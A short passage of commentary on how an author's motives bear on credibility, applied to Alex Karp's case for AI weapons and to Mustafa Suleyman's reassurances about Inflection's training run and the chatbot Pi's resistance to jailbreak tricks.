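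An author's motive matters when readers can't check a claim themselves, because the author's word is weaker evidence if he would have made the claim whether or not it was true. Motive can also affect what an author leaves out. Karp may be right that rivals will build AI weapons whatever Americans do, but he has little reason to collect cases in which targeting software led soldiers to the wrong building, so his readers should look for those elsewhere.

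Suleyman's reassurances deserve more of this suspicion than his warnings, although critics have mostly applied it to the warnings. He said that Inflection's training run was safe, when calling it unsafe would have idled several hundred million dollars' worth of chips. He also said that Pi resisted every known trick for getting around a chatbot's rules, even though researchers had shown that summer that such tricks worked on several leading chatbots. Nobody outside Inflection could inspect the training run, and he had far more to lose by admitting a danger there than by describing one elsewhere.
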